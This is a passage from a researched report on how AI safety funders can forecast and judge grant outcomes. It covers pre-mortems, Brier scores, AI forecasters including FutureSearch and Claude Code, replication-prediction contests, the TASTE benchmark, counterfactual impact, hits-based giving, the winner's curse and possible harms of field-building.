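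This is encouraging because the cadets had to carry out their plans. But they could correct a mistake within minutes, while a hub might take a year to find out that nobody senior is coming. Dickinson suggests repeating the exercise halfway through a project, when teams may be more willing to change course. A funder could do this before deciding whether to renew the hub's grant. His proposal rests mainly on research into how teams work and on feedback from 14 business students, so nobody knows whether the second session is worth the time.

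Looking for risks can also make a plan worse. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used pre-mortems in government, warn that participants may weaken a strategy by trying in vain to remove every risk, and that a very low-risk plan may have little upside. The hub's founders could avoid most of the failures in the table by moving to London, but then the funder would be paying for another hub in a city that already has plenty of senior researchers.

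### When does lower confidence help?

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a plan for dealing with swine flu. Some did a pre-mortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or were in a control group. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence also recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

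Klein invented the method he was testing, but a smaller study, also co-written by Veinott, found a similar effect. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 53 students evaluate a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The difference was large, at about 0.8 standard deviations.

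Neither result shows that the students' new level of confidence was more accurate. A drop in confidence improves a forecast only if the forecaster was too confident to begin with. If a forecaster gives every project the same probability p, and a share q of the projects succeed, their Brier score is:

Brier score = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

Suppose 60% of a funder's grants succeed, and a pre-mortem lowers every forecast by 20 percentage points.

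| Forecaster | Before | Brier score | After | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too optimistic | 80% | 0.28 | 60% | 0.24 |
| Calibrated | 60% | 0.24 | 40% | 0.28 |
| Too pessimistic | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.33 |

Lowering the probabilities improves the optimist's score by exactly as much as it worsens the calibrated forecaster's. Open Philanthropy's staff were already well calibrated on average, so taking ten points off each of their probabilities would have worsened their Brier score from 0.217 to about 0.23. A similar cut would have helped the overoptimistic traders in replication markets.

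Applicants are more likely than a funder's staff to be overconfident, so pre-mortems may do more for their forecasts. But pre-mortems may also help applicants blame someone else. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. They predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a pre-mortem were less confident, especially compared with people who had imagined doing well. They also blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather.

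A founder doing a pre-mortem on her own hub might therefore list visa rules and a fall in donations but leave out her lack of management experience. The funder could ask her for at least three causes she could have prevented, or ask one of her colleagues to make a separate list. There is little evidence for either fix.

Gandhi and colleagues also found no difference in whether people acted to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing their prediction. That is discouraging for a funder who hopes a pre-mortem will make staff look harder at a grant. It doesn't necessarily contradict the cadets' better performance, because the cadets were planning a task together, while most of Gandhi and colleagues' participants were predicting sports results they couldn't influence.

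The number of reasons people have to list may also matter. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students to list either three or 12 thoughts about success or failure around the time of a real exam. The students' judgements depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on their content. If people struggle to think of a twelfth way for the hub to fail, they might take the difficulty as a sign that it is fairly unlikely to fail.

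A full session also takes a lot of staff time. Eight people meeting for three hours would use 24 hours, which is hard to justify for a $40,000 career grant. Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between students who did a pre-mortem alone and those who did it in a group, although with 43 students they could easily have missed one. For small grants, an investigator could spend 15 minutes listing ways the project could fail by herself, but she would miss whatever only her colleagues know.

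### What happens to the probabilities?

To improve forecasts of individual grants, pre-mortems would have to lower some forecasts more than others. Suppose a funder's investigator runs pre-mortems on two hubs. In the first, people realise that the founders haven't spoken to a single senior researcher about moving to the hub. In the second, they raise only the usual worries about money and visas. If the investigator lowers her forecast for the first hub by 20 points and leaves the second alone, the exercise may have improved her ability to tell good grants from bad ones. If she lowers both by 20 points, she will rank them as before.

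The experiment that comes closest to testing this used AI forecasters. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 100 questions about events in late 2024, using 38 prompts. Adding a pre-mortem improved the average Brier score by 0.008 compared with simply asking for a probability. That gain is small relative to the models' average scores of 0.21 to 0.23, and it may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 0.019 to a worsening of about 0.003. A second study combined the pre-mortem with other techniques and didn't find a significant improvement either.

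The pre-mortem didn't make the models more cautious. Their forecasts were 15 points away from 50% on average, compared with 13 points for the plain question. But this is a poor guide to how a pre-mortem would affect a funder's staff, because the models answered alone, and Klein designed the method for teams in which someone knows about a problem but is too polite to mention it.

For the hub, the investigator could write down a probability before the pre-mortem, another after hearing the causes of failure, and a third once the funder has changed the plan. That would take a few minutes, and after several dozen grants the funder could see whether the second set of forecasts scored better than the first, as long as both were about the original plan and the funder had left it unchanged. (Choosing at random which grants get a pre-mortem would be a better test.)

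Miller and Rosenblum avoided written records because they worried about leaks. A funder has the same worry, because the hub's director might read that three people expected her to burn out. The funder could keep the list of causes private or destroy it, but it needs to keep the probabilities to find out whether the exercise made them more accurate.

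## Can AI systems forecast grant outcomes better?

AI systems can forecast a grant's outcome for a few dollars, but nobody yet knows how accurate they are about AI safety grants. The evidence from related tasks is mixed. Automated forecasts of which studies will replicate improved from useless to fairly informative, then did worse on studies from a different project. AI models' judgments of AI safety research proposals have matched experts' opinions little better than guesses would.

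### Forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals

The closest attempt comes from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety projects that were looking for money on 31 July 2026, with funding goals from $50,000 to $2.9 million. The company's AI forecaster estimated each project's chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of its goal or all of it. The forecaster ran an average of 78 web searches per project. All 54 forecasts cost $57, or about $3 per project.

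Success meant that by the end of 2028, a named outsider had taken a public action that took significant resources and relied on the project's new work. For example, an AI developer documenting its use of a project's tool in an official model evaluation would count, but a passing citation wouldn't.

A forecast of a project's chance of success may be higher when the question says a donor will pay for all of it, partly because donors tend to pick good projects. FutureSearch therefore asked what the donation itself would change. Its forecasts for a donation of $0 also account for the possibility that other donors would step in.

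| Project | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Amount sought | Chance with $0 | Chance with full amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, a campaign group | 250 members of parliament, in the European Parliament or G7 countries other than the US, back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |
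| GPAI Policy Lab, which is building tools to prove how a developer trained a model | A recognised outside body uses, tests or cites the tools | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% |
| Foresight Institute AI Nodes, which hosts researchers in two cities | Unaffiliated AI safety groups adopt two of the residents' outputs | $503,000 | 16% | 29% |
| AI Safety Camp, 12th edition | Recognised AI safety groups adopt two of the camp's outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |

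The forecaster gives Tarbell the best chance of success of the 18 projects, but a donation would barely change it because the organisation already has a budget of several million dollars. ControlAI starts with a much lower chance and would gain the most from a donation. AI Safety Camp would probably fail even with full funding, though the forecaster estimates that $50,000 would raise its chance of success by ten percentage points.

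The camp's low forecast is weak evidence about whether it is good at field-building. FutureSearch judged the camp by a question that excluded hiring, so the camp could launch ten research careers and still count as a failure. The company also left out projects that didn't suit its definition of success, such as Mox, a community space. A funder could ask the same forecaster how many participants will work in AI safety a year later, but FutureSearch didn't try this.

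None of the forecasts will resolve before the end of 2028. FutureSearch says its forecaster has beaten all leading off-the-shelf AI agents on thousands of other questions, but it gives no scores in the case study and has an obvious interest in its forecaster looking good.

Even the results in 2028 won't settle the question. Each project will end up with only one level of funding, so at least 36 of the 54 forecasts can never be scored. Eighteen outcomes is also a small sample. The forecasts for a donation of $0 gave an average chance of success of 33%. Even if all 18 of those probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a one-in-six chance that they scored worse than a forecast of 33% for every project.

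### A second AI agent disagreed

FutureSearch gave three of the projects to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same questions and background. For Transluce, which builds tools for overseeing AI models, the two forecasters nearly agreed on the chance of success with a donation of $0, at 21% and 25%. They disagreed about the other two:

- For ControlAI, FutureSearch's forecaster said 39% and Claude said 55%.
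- For the GPAI Policy Lab, FutureSearch's forecaster said 11% and Claude said 28%.

Claude seems to have overcounted ControlAI's supporters by accepting the group's claim of more than 125 in the British parliament and 30 in Canada. FutureSearch's forecaster found only 120 to 130 who met the question's rules, which exclude members of devolved parliaments and people whom ControlAI doesn't list individually. On that count, ControlAI would need about four new names a month for 29 months. Claude also presented an evaluation of the campaign as independent, even though it opens with a disclaimer that its authors overlapped with ControlAI's staff.

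Claude found useful evidence about the GPAI Policy Lab that the other forecaster had missed. The lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act, and enforcement of the act's rules for general-purpose AI began in August 2026. This shows that $3 worth of searching can miss important facts, though it doesn't make 28% the better forecast.

These gaps are large compared with the effects that donors want to measure. The two agents' forecasts of the GPAI Policy Lab's chance of success with no donation differed by 17 percentage points, while FutureSearch's forecaster estimated that a $2.47 million donation would add 16 points. Two forecasts can differ on a project's overall chance of success and still agree on how much a donation would raise it. FutureSearch didn't publish Claude's forecasts for the other funding levels, so we can't tell whether that happened here.

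The 18 forecasts may also share errors. FutureSearch's forecaster compared each project with related forecasts and then slightly lowered most of its estimates, usually because governments and AI developers rarely give outsiders formal credit. If that turns out to be wrong, most of the forecasts will be too low. A human evaluator can make the same kind of mistake, but a funder with several evaluators has some protection against it.

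### What happened when the answers were known?

The best test of automated forecasting on a similar task is the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a public contest run by the Center for Open Science. Teams used language models or other automated methods to estimate the chance that each research finding on a list would replicate. They received the text of each claim and, where available, its effect size and p-value.

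| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Findings scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams with a Brier score better than 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Findings that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the first round, every team would have done better by answering 50% each time. The teams had results from hundreds of earlier replications to train on, but their forecasts contained almost no information about which findings would hold up.

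Before the second round, the organisers released the answers from the first. The new findings came from the same research programme, SCORE. This time every team beat 0.25. About 78% of the findings that teams rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. The extra training data probably helped, but we can't tell how much, because seven of the 15 teams were new and AI models had improved between rounds.

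The third round used findings from a separate project on health behaviour, and the results were worse. The Center for Open Science suggests that this was partly because the base rate changed. Teams had seen slightly more than half of the earlier findings replicate, so they may have expected the same again, but only 46% of the new findings replicated.

The change in the base rate can explain only a small part of the decline. If an otherwise calibrated forecaster puts every probability nine points too high, their Brier score gets worse by 0.09², or about 0.008. Several teams had relatively poor scores in the third round, so they must have made other mistakes too. In particular, the highest-rated findings replicated much less often than the teams expected. With only 41 findings, some of the decline could also be due to chance.

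The teams' rankings were more accurate than their probabilities. In the third round, 61% of the findings they ranked in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% of those in the bottom fifth. Forecasts like these could still help a funder decide which applications to read first. The figures somewhat overstate the teams' accuracy, though, because they use each team's best set of forecasts, which nobody could have identified beforehand.

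The organisers want models to score consistently below 0.20 before they consider automated forecasting a workable way to evaluate research. Human traders scored about 0.19 in four earlier replication projects, but they were forecasting different studies.

AI safety funders are in a worse position than the teams in the first round. Those teams had hundreds of scored replications to learn from, but these didn't help until the teams also had answers from the same programme. No funder has published even a few dozen scored forecasts of field-building grants. The job market for AI safety researchers also changes quickly, so an AI forecaster that learned from 2024 fellowships could misjudge the 2027 base rate by much more than nine points.

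### Can AI models judge AI safety proposals?

Funders could also ask an AI model which of two proposals is better, without asking for a probability. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time. The estimated rate for other human researchers was 77%.

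Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test included only judgements the researchers were confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

A score of 60% on 92 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing. About 95% of people who tossed a coin for each pair would score between 40% and 60%, and Baig and colleagues report that the models they tested scored from about 41% to 60%. But Fable 5 showed some skill on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. It matched the researchers on 69% of those, which would rarely happen by luck.

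Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance on the test, even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. But each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the test can't reliably show which model has the best judgement.

The 77% figure for humans is generous, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that the fairest comparison is between a model and a pair of researchers who have talked. A commenter estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web. Researchers and models might both do better with more time and information.

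A bigger limitation for funders is that the test measures agreement with experts. Nobody carried out the proposals, so nobody knows which would have produced better research. Suppose experts pick the better of two proposals 70% of the time, and a model agrees with them 60% of the time whether or not they are right. The model would then pick the better proposal 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). A model could also score badly because it uses relevant information that the experts miss, though there is no evidence of that.

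An AI system can match expert opinion without being able to predict results. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three AI systems to predict what experts would think of a study's chances of replicating. The systems matched the spread of expert opinion modestly well but couldn't predict which findings would replicate.

Researchers have started to build tests that use later events instead. *TastyBench* checks whether models can predict which approaches will be fruitful, as measured by how quickly papers gain citations. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The agents were good at choosing broad directions but much worse at choosing specific approaches. Both tests are about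 choosing research, so neither would help much with a grant for a new hub.

### Questions with little public information

AI can be competitive with people on general forecasting questions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the combined forecasts of many language models matched or nearly matched those of human crowds.

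That result may not carry over to small grants. An AI system forecasting whether a bill will pass can read news reports, polls and the history of similar bills faster than any person. For someone applying for $40,000 to change careers, the only information available may be an application and a LinkedIn profile. With nothing else to go on, an AI forecaster should stay close to the base rate, which a funder could do without AI.

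The 18 projects in FutureSearch's exercise were unusually easy to research because all of them were raising money in public and many had been running for years. Its forecaster would probably find much less about a first-time organiser in a new city, the kind of applicant that people also judge least well.

People may be able to supply some of what the AI lacks. Chakravorti and colleagues ran prediction markets in which people traded alongside computer programs trained on 402 earlier replications. The programs used 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it was published, while the people could read the whole paper. The mixed markets were at least as accurate as program-only markets in most fields, but less accurate in marketing and education. Each field had only five studies, so all of these results are weak evidence.

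Chakravorti and colleagues describe an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make their combined judgement worse. If everyone moves towards the same advice, their errors no longer cancel out when the group averages its forecasts. A funder can avoid this by having staff write down their own probabilities before they see the AI's.

### What cheap forecasts make possible

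A funder could get AI forecasts for 1,000 applications for around $3,200, less than a tenth of the average Long-Term Future Fund grant. Prediction markets on whether studies would replicate took roughly 20 hours of traders' time per study, which is too much for a funder to spend on every applicant.

AI forecasts cost little, so a funder could compare forecasts for the same project at several budgets, as FutureSearch did, or ask about delivery, jobs and outside use separately. It could also give the AI only a one-line description of a project, then check whether adding the full application changes the forecast. Open Philanthropy's predictions had only one forecast per question, and an AI could add a second for almost nothing.

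Low-cost searches can also catch out-of-date claims. FutureSearch's forecaster reported that Timaeus, which had requested funding in 2024, had since merged into a much larger organisation, so a donation would now make little difference to it. It also found that Apart Research was still running about a year after warning in its proposal that its funding was about to expire. Staff would want to check such findings, since FutureSearch verified the most important claims for only three of the 18 projects. But checking a specific claim takes minutes, and a busy grantmaker might not have thought to look for it.

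### What they miss

FutureSearch's forecaster contacted none of the applicants and had no access to private information. A funder might learn from a former colleague that a founder never finishes projects, or from its files that the founder's last grant report arrived eight months late. It is unclear how much such information matters, since MATS found that the identity of an applicant's referees added little to its other scores. A funder could give its files to an AI system, but referees might be less frank if they knew their comments would be shared this way.

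A forecaster that answers a narrow question can also miss serious problems. FutureSearch warns that its tool gives little attention to red flags that hardly affect the outcome being forecast. For example, evidence that a director mistreats staff might not change the chance that a government cites the organisation's next memo, but most funders would want to know about it before paying for a residential fellowship.

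Applicants will also learn to tailor their writing to the model. MATS flagged 24 applicants for cheating on a test of research judgement for its summer 2026 programme. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 of applicants in the highest category, so the scores alone would have placed them among the best candidates. Three of them still ended up on mentors' ranked lists.

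Low prices make this problem worse, because applicants can buy the same forecasts. Someone seeking $40,000 could run 20 drafts of a proposal through a public forecasting tool for about $60 and submit the one with the highest forecast. Some revisions might improve the project, such as adding an experienced mentor, but others would only improve the wording, and the funder's forecaster would have trouble telling the difference. Claims that a third party can confirm, such as a signed lease or a mentor's agreement to take part, are harder to fake than a well-written plan.

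## Does a forecast of success tell a funder what to fund?

A forecast of success isn't enough to choose between grants, because the project most likely to succeed may be the one that needs the money least. A funder also has to estimate what would happen without the grant, how much good success would do and whether the project could cause harm. Those estimates are harder to check than a forecast of success, and researchers who know AI safety well disagree widely about how much past grants were worth.

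### The likelier success can be the worse grant

Suppose two projects each ask for $100,000 and would be equally valuable if they succeeded. Project A is an established course with other income, and Project B is a new hub with none.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if funded | 80% | 25% |
| Chance of success if not funded | 70% | 5% |
| Gain from the grant | 10 points | 20 points |
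| Cost per extra success | $1 million | $500,000 |

A funder who looks only at the first row will choose A, but the grant does twice as much for B. In general:

expected value of a grant = (chance of success with it − chance without it) × value of success

A would be the better choice only if its success were worth more than twice as much as B's.

A funder's success rate can therefore also be misleading. With 100 grants to projects like A, a funder could expect 80 successes but would have caused only 10 of them. With 100 grants to projects like B, it could expect only 25 successes but would have caused 20 of them.

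Both forecasts have to be about the same project, as they were in FutureSearch's exercise. If a forecaster based B's 5% on hubs that funders turned down, part of the gap between 5% and 25% may be due to those hubs being weaker. The forecaster should instead imagine the same hub and founders with and without the money.

A difference between two forecasts is also less certain than either forecast. If both of A's forecasts are typically off by 10 points and the errors are independent, the estimated gain will typically be off by about 14 points, which is more than the gain itself. But some of the error should cancel, since a forecaster who overrates a team will probably overrate it in both scenarios.

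### What would other funders do?

A project that one funder turns down may get the money from another. If q is the chance that this happens, then:

chance of success without your grant = q × chance with the money + (1 − q) × chance without any

Suppose a hub has a 60% chance of success with funding and a 10% chance without it. If there is a 20% chance that another funder would step in, the hub's chance of success without your grant is 20%, so the grant adds 40 percentage points. If the chance of another funder stepping in is 65%, the hub's chance of success without your grant is 42.5%, so the grant adds only 17.5 points.

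The 20% and 65% come from GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024), which discusses a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs. GiveWell estimated a 20% chance in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo that one of the two largest malaria funders would replace its money. Partly because of this difference, it estimated that the programme was about 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash in Sokoto, but only about 11 times as cost-effective in Togo.

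When one funder pays for something another would have funded, the other can spend its money elsewhere. GiveWell assumed that money freed up at the large malaria funders would do 14% as much good as the malaria programme. Each dollar therefore keeps 83% of its value in Sokoto (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14) but only 44% in Togo (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14).

An AI safety funder might lose much less. Suppose there is a 65% chance that Coefficient Giving would have paid for the hub, and that its next-best grant is 80% as good. A smaller funder who pays instead still gets 87% of the hub's value (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.8). Funding a project that another funder would have supported is wasteful only if the other funder has nothing nearly as good to spend the money on.

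Grants can also attract money from other funders. In a hypothetical example in GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018), a charity spends $5,000, which leads a government to spend another $5,000, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250 lives, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750. If a seed grant helps a fellowship raise $500,000, the funder should subtract what that money would have achieved elsewhere.

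When a reader asked where figures like 20% and 65% come from, a GiveWell staff member called them "necessarily subjective guesses". In AI safety, such guesses will go out of date quickly as funding grows. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $409 million to the field in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. Lightcone Commons now expects its first round to total about $45 million, well above its original estimate. But small applicants still can't count on a second chance. A new programme, grantmaking.ai, funded only 33 of its 581 applicants in a round that closed in July.

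Funders may also base their decisions on what they expect other funders to do. *When you donate can matter more than where*, a 2026 essay from Manifund, describes "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for someone else to pay. If two funders each think the other will probably support a hub, both may decide that it doesn't need their money, and the hub gets nothing. Lightcone Commons tries to reduce this problem by letting selected people make grants immediately, then repaying them from the project's share of the next round.

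### Does a high success rate mean too little risk?

In the examples so far, every success has been worth the same. Open Philanthropy argued in 2016 that a few enormous successes probably account for much of the good that philanthropy does, and called its approach "hits-based giving". It valued a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. Philanthropists can take such risks because they don't answer to voters or shareholders, and ideas with strong evidence often already have funding.

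If this is right, a high success rate can be a bad sign. Suppose a cautious funder makes 20 grants that each have a 90% chance of producing one unit of value, and a bold funder makes 20 that each have a 5% chance of producing 40 units. The cautious funder can expect 18 units and the bold funder 40, even though the bold funder can expect 19 of its 20 grants to fail.

Twenty failed grants are only weak evidence of whether a funder is bold or bad. The bold funder has a 36% chance of seeing all 20 grants fail, compared with 82% for a funder whose grants each have only a 1% chance of a hit.

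For this reason, people drew opposite conclusions from the Long-Term Future Fund's 30–40% success rate. Sempere found it disappointing at first, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader's immediate reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another found it odd to be more impressed by a fund when more of its grants fail, which makes sense only if the grants that risk failure also have a chance of much greater success. Sempere's grades couldn't settle the argument because he judged each grant against what was expected of it, and nearly all the value could still have come from a single grant.

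In July 2022 the fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to make a video game about why an AI system might resist being switched off. In the discussion *Review of past grants*, the fund's main evaluator agreed that the developer didn't seem to have done much with the money and that the grant was bad in retrospect. But he called such grants "extremely high variance" and said that most early-stage projects of this kind produce nothing. He may well be right, but someone with no talent for picking successful projects could defend any failure the same way.

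A commenter replied that hits-based giving only makes sense "if you actually hit every now and then", and wanted funders to label their long shots in advance. Otherwise a funder can take credit for every success and excuse every failure as a long shot. Labelling the long shots and defining a hit makes the funder's claim testable. A funder that gives each of 100 grants a 5% chance of becoming a hit should expect about five hits. If the forecasts were right and the grants independent, it would get one or none only about 4% of the time.

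In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for a study of older funders' hits, such as one comparing the biggest foundations' successes with their total spending between 1975 and 2000. He dropped the plan in 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

Without such counts, funders mostly have success stories. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a students' side project that grew into MATS. (The chief executive mentions that his wife now works at MATS.) The story shows that a small field-building grant can lead to something large, but not how many similar grants achieved little.

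It is also hard to measure how successful a project was. Manifund's essay estimates that the money Timaeus raised in 2023 "returned" 53 times its value. Timaeus later merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, and the essay credits Timaeus with a fifth of that. The fifth is a guess, and the calculation measures what a later funder was willing to pay, not what the research achieved. It also does not account for the chance that Timaeus would have found other funding.

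### Do experts agree on what a grant was worth?

For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere asked six researchers to compare the value of 15 pieces of research. They used an app to view two pieces at a time and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. Large differences were expected, since the pieces ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

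The researchers mostly agreed on how the pieces ranked in value but not on the size of the gaps. One put the most valuable piece about 100,000 times above the least valuable, while another put it about 4 trillion times above. They also contradicted themselves. One researcher's step-by-step comparisons implied that one piece was 400 times as valuable as another, but he said 33 times when he compared the two directly. Another took particular care to be consistent, yet two ways of working out one of his comparisons gave 10 times and 50,000 times.

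The researchers in the first experiment had spent only an hour or two on the task. For a second experiment, described in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere again recruited six researchers, four of them from the first group. They compared nine grants made several years earlier, including field-building grants such as a fellowship for PhD students and a retraining programme. Most valued the grants first by comparing pairs and then by comparing each grant with a common yardstick, such as a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

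A researcher's two 90% ranges for the same grant often didn't overlap. Many researchers also thought one grant accounted for most of the value. One researcher assigned 71% of the total value to a grant for AI governance research at Oxford and 21% to the next best grant, which left 8% for the other seven.

After an hour's discussion, the researchers' ranges mostly overlapped. Sempere took this as a weak sign of accuracy, since they might have learned from one another or simply given in to social pressure. They had also all read a briefing that included some of his opinions. Even overlapping ranges can differ greatly. For one grant, one researcher's range ran from 48 to 90 and another's from 0.1 to 1,000.

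For important decisions, Sempere recommends modelling each step by which a grant could matter. This makes the assumptions easier to challenge, but not necessarily more reliable. In a quick example, he estimated that the Oxford group had reduced the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points. After he replaced single numbers with ranges and changed his mind about one of them, he got 0.52. (The numbers in his first version actually multiply to 0.16.)

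If experts can't agree on what a grant achieved, how accurate a forecast of its value appears will depend partly on who judges the grant. Suppose two judges' ratings correlate 0.5 because each judge makes independent errors. Even forecasts that matched every grant's true value would then have a correlation of only √0.5, or 0.71, with one judge's ratings. Averaging the ratings of six such judges would raise this limit to 0.93. Forecasters may still learn to predict the judges' tastes instead of the grants' value.

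More facts don't always settle such disagreements. In the debate about Lone Pine Games, one commenter said that an earlier game about a dangerous AI, Universal Paperclips, had attracted 450,000 players in 11 days but had almost no lasting effect that he could trace. The fund's evaluator knew several people who had picked up AI safety ideas from the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

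Funders with identical forecasts can also make opposite decisions because they have different values. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how much money in a good grantmaker's hands 50 people with experience in AI alignment considered as valuable as one extra technical researcher. The median was $125,000, but answers varied widely. Suppose a $500,000 fellowship will add three researchers who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field. A funder who accepts the median would value the three at $375,000 and reject the fellowship, while one who values each researcher at $300,000 would value them at $900,000 and fund it.

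### Why the best-looking grants disappoint

Suppose five projects are each worth $100,000. A funder who doesn't know this estimates their values at $60,000, $80,000, $100,000, $120,000 and $140,000. The estimates are right on average, but the funder picks the highest, expects $140,000 of value and gets $100,000. This effect is called the winner's curse, and it happens because the highest estimate is usually highest partly because it is too high by chance.

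The same thing happens when projects differ in value. Suppose the true values of 100 applications average $100,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000, and the funder's errors have the same standard deviation. If both follow bell curves, the ten highest estimates will average about $150,000, but those projects will be worth about $125,000 on average.

To correct for this, the funder can move each estimate towards the average, much as Kahneman and Tversky's formula does. The corrected value keeps a share w of the gap between the estimate and the average:

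w = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (typical error)²]

In the example with 100 applications, w is 0.5, so an estimate of $150,000 becomes $125,000. For the five identical projects, w is zero, and every estimate becomes $100,000. If two evaluators score the same applications separately, the correlation between their scores is a rough guide to w, though it will be too high if they make the same mistakes.

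The correction can change the projects' ranking when some are harder to judge than others. Suppose the funder values a familiar kind of course at $130,000, with a typical error of $10,000, and a new hub at $160,000, with a typical error of $40,000. If true values average $100,000 with a spread of $20,000, the corrected values are $124,000 for the course and $112,000 for the hub. The course then ranks above the hub.

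That could be a mistake if hubs vary more in value than courses do. With a spread of $40,000 among hubs, the hub's corrected value would be $130,000, again higher than the course's. The formula also works poorly when a few projects are worth hundreds of times the average, because it can treat a real hit's high estimate as an error and shrink it. A funder looking for hits therefore needs to know how much past projects of each kind have varied in value, which Sempere's experiments show is hard to measure.

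Optimism makes the winner's curse worse. In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving says it suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which it considers a practical reason to prefer less risky grants in some cases.

The curse can also arise across funders. If ten funders consider a project and only one likes it, that one may have overestimated it the most. For a similar reason, Open Philanthropy was wary of projects that seemed to suit another funder, because that funder might have had good reason to turn them down. But its ideal grant was one whose promise few others could see, so it couldn't treat other funders' lack of interest as decisive.

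### Success can come with harm

A forecast of success doesn't distinguish a project that achieves nothing from one that does harm. Coefficient Giving therefore considers the worst plausible case as well as the best, and gives the example of a badly run advocacy campaign that sets back a policy goal. *Hits or misses based giving* also argues that funders should count both hits and harmful "misses".

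A field-building project can do harm even when it meets its targets. A fellowship that teaches people how language models work may lead some of them to work on capabilities instead of safety. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many trainees take capabilities jobs.

Suppose 12 of a fellowship's 20 graduates go into AI safety and two go into capabilities. The funder thinks that three of the 12 wouldn't have entered AI safety without the fellowship, and that one of the two wouldn't have entered capabilities. The net benefit, measured in safety careers, is then:

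3 − (1 × harm of one capabilities career)

If one capabilities career does as much harm as a safety career does good, the fellowship is worth two safety careers. If it does three times as much, the fellowship is worth nothing, and if it does five times as much, the fellowship does more harm than good. A forecast that at least ten graduates would work in AI safety would come true in all three cases. People disagree about how harmful capabilities jobs are, and some would argue that cautious employees make an AI company safer.

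This problem also arose in Sempere's second experiment. The researchers disagreed about to what extent grants could have negative value, and his method of averaging their answers failed because he hadn't allowed for negative numbers.

According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (funded by Jaan Tallinn since 2019) set up a panel of nine outside organisations in 2026 to advise on grants where people disagree about whether the project would do more good than harm. The fund asked the panel to review 30 to 35 proposals and give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain. The panel can't veto a grant.

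An applicant turned down by one funder can go to another. Suppose ten funders independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. There is a 65% chance that at least one of them will fund it. Real funders' mistakes are less independent, because funders talk to one another and rely on the same references. Still, a funder who is the only one to favor a risky project should find out whether the others turned it down because they expected it to do harm.

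## What evidence should AI safety funders collect?

Funders could fill many of the gaps in the evidence by writing down forecasts before each decision, having someone else check the outcomes, and following up with the applicants they turned down. This would take a few hours per grant. Most funders make too few grants to learn much on their own, so they would also need to pool their records.

### What to record before a decision

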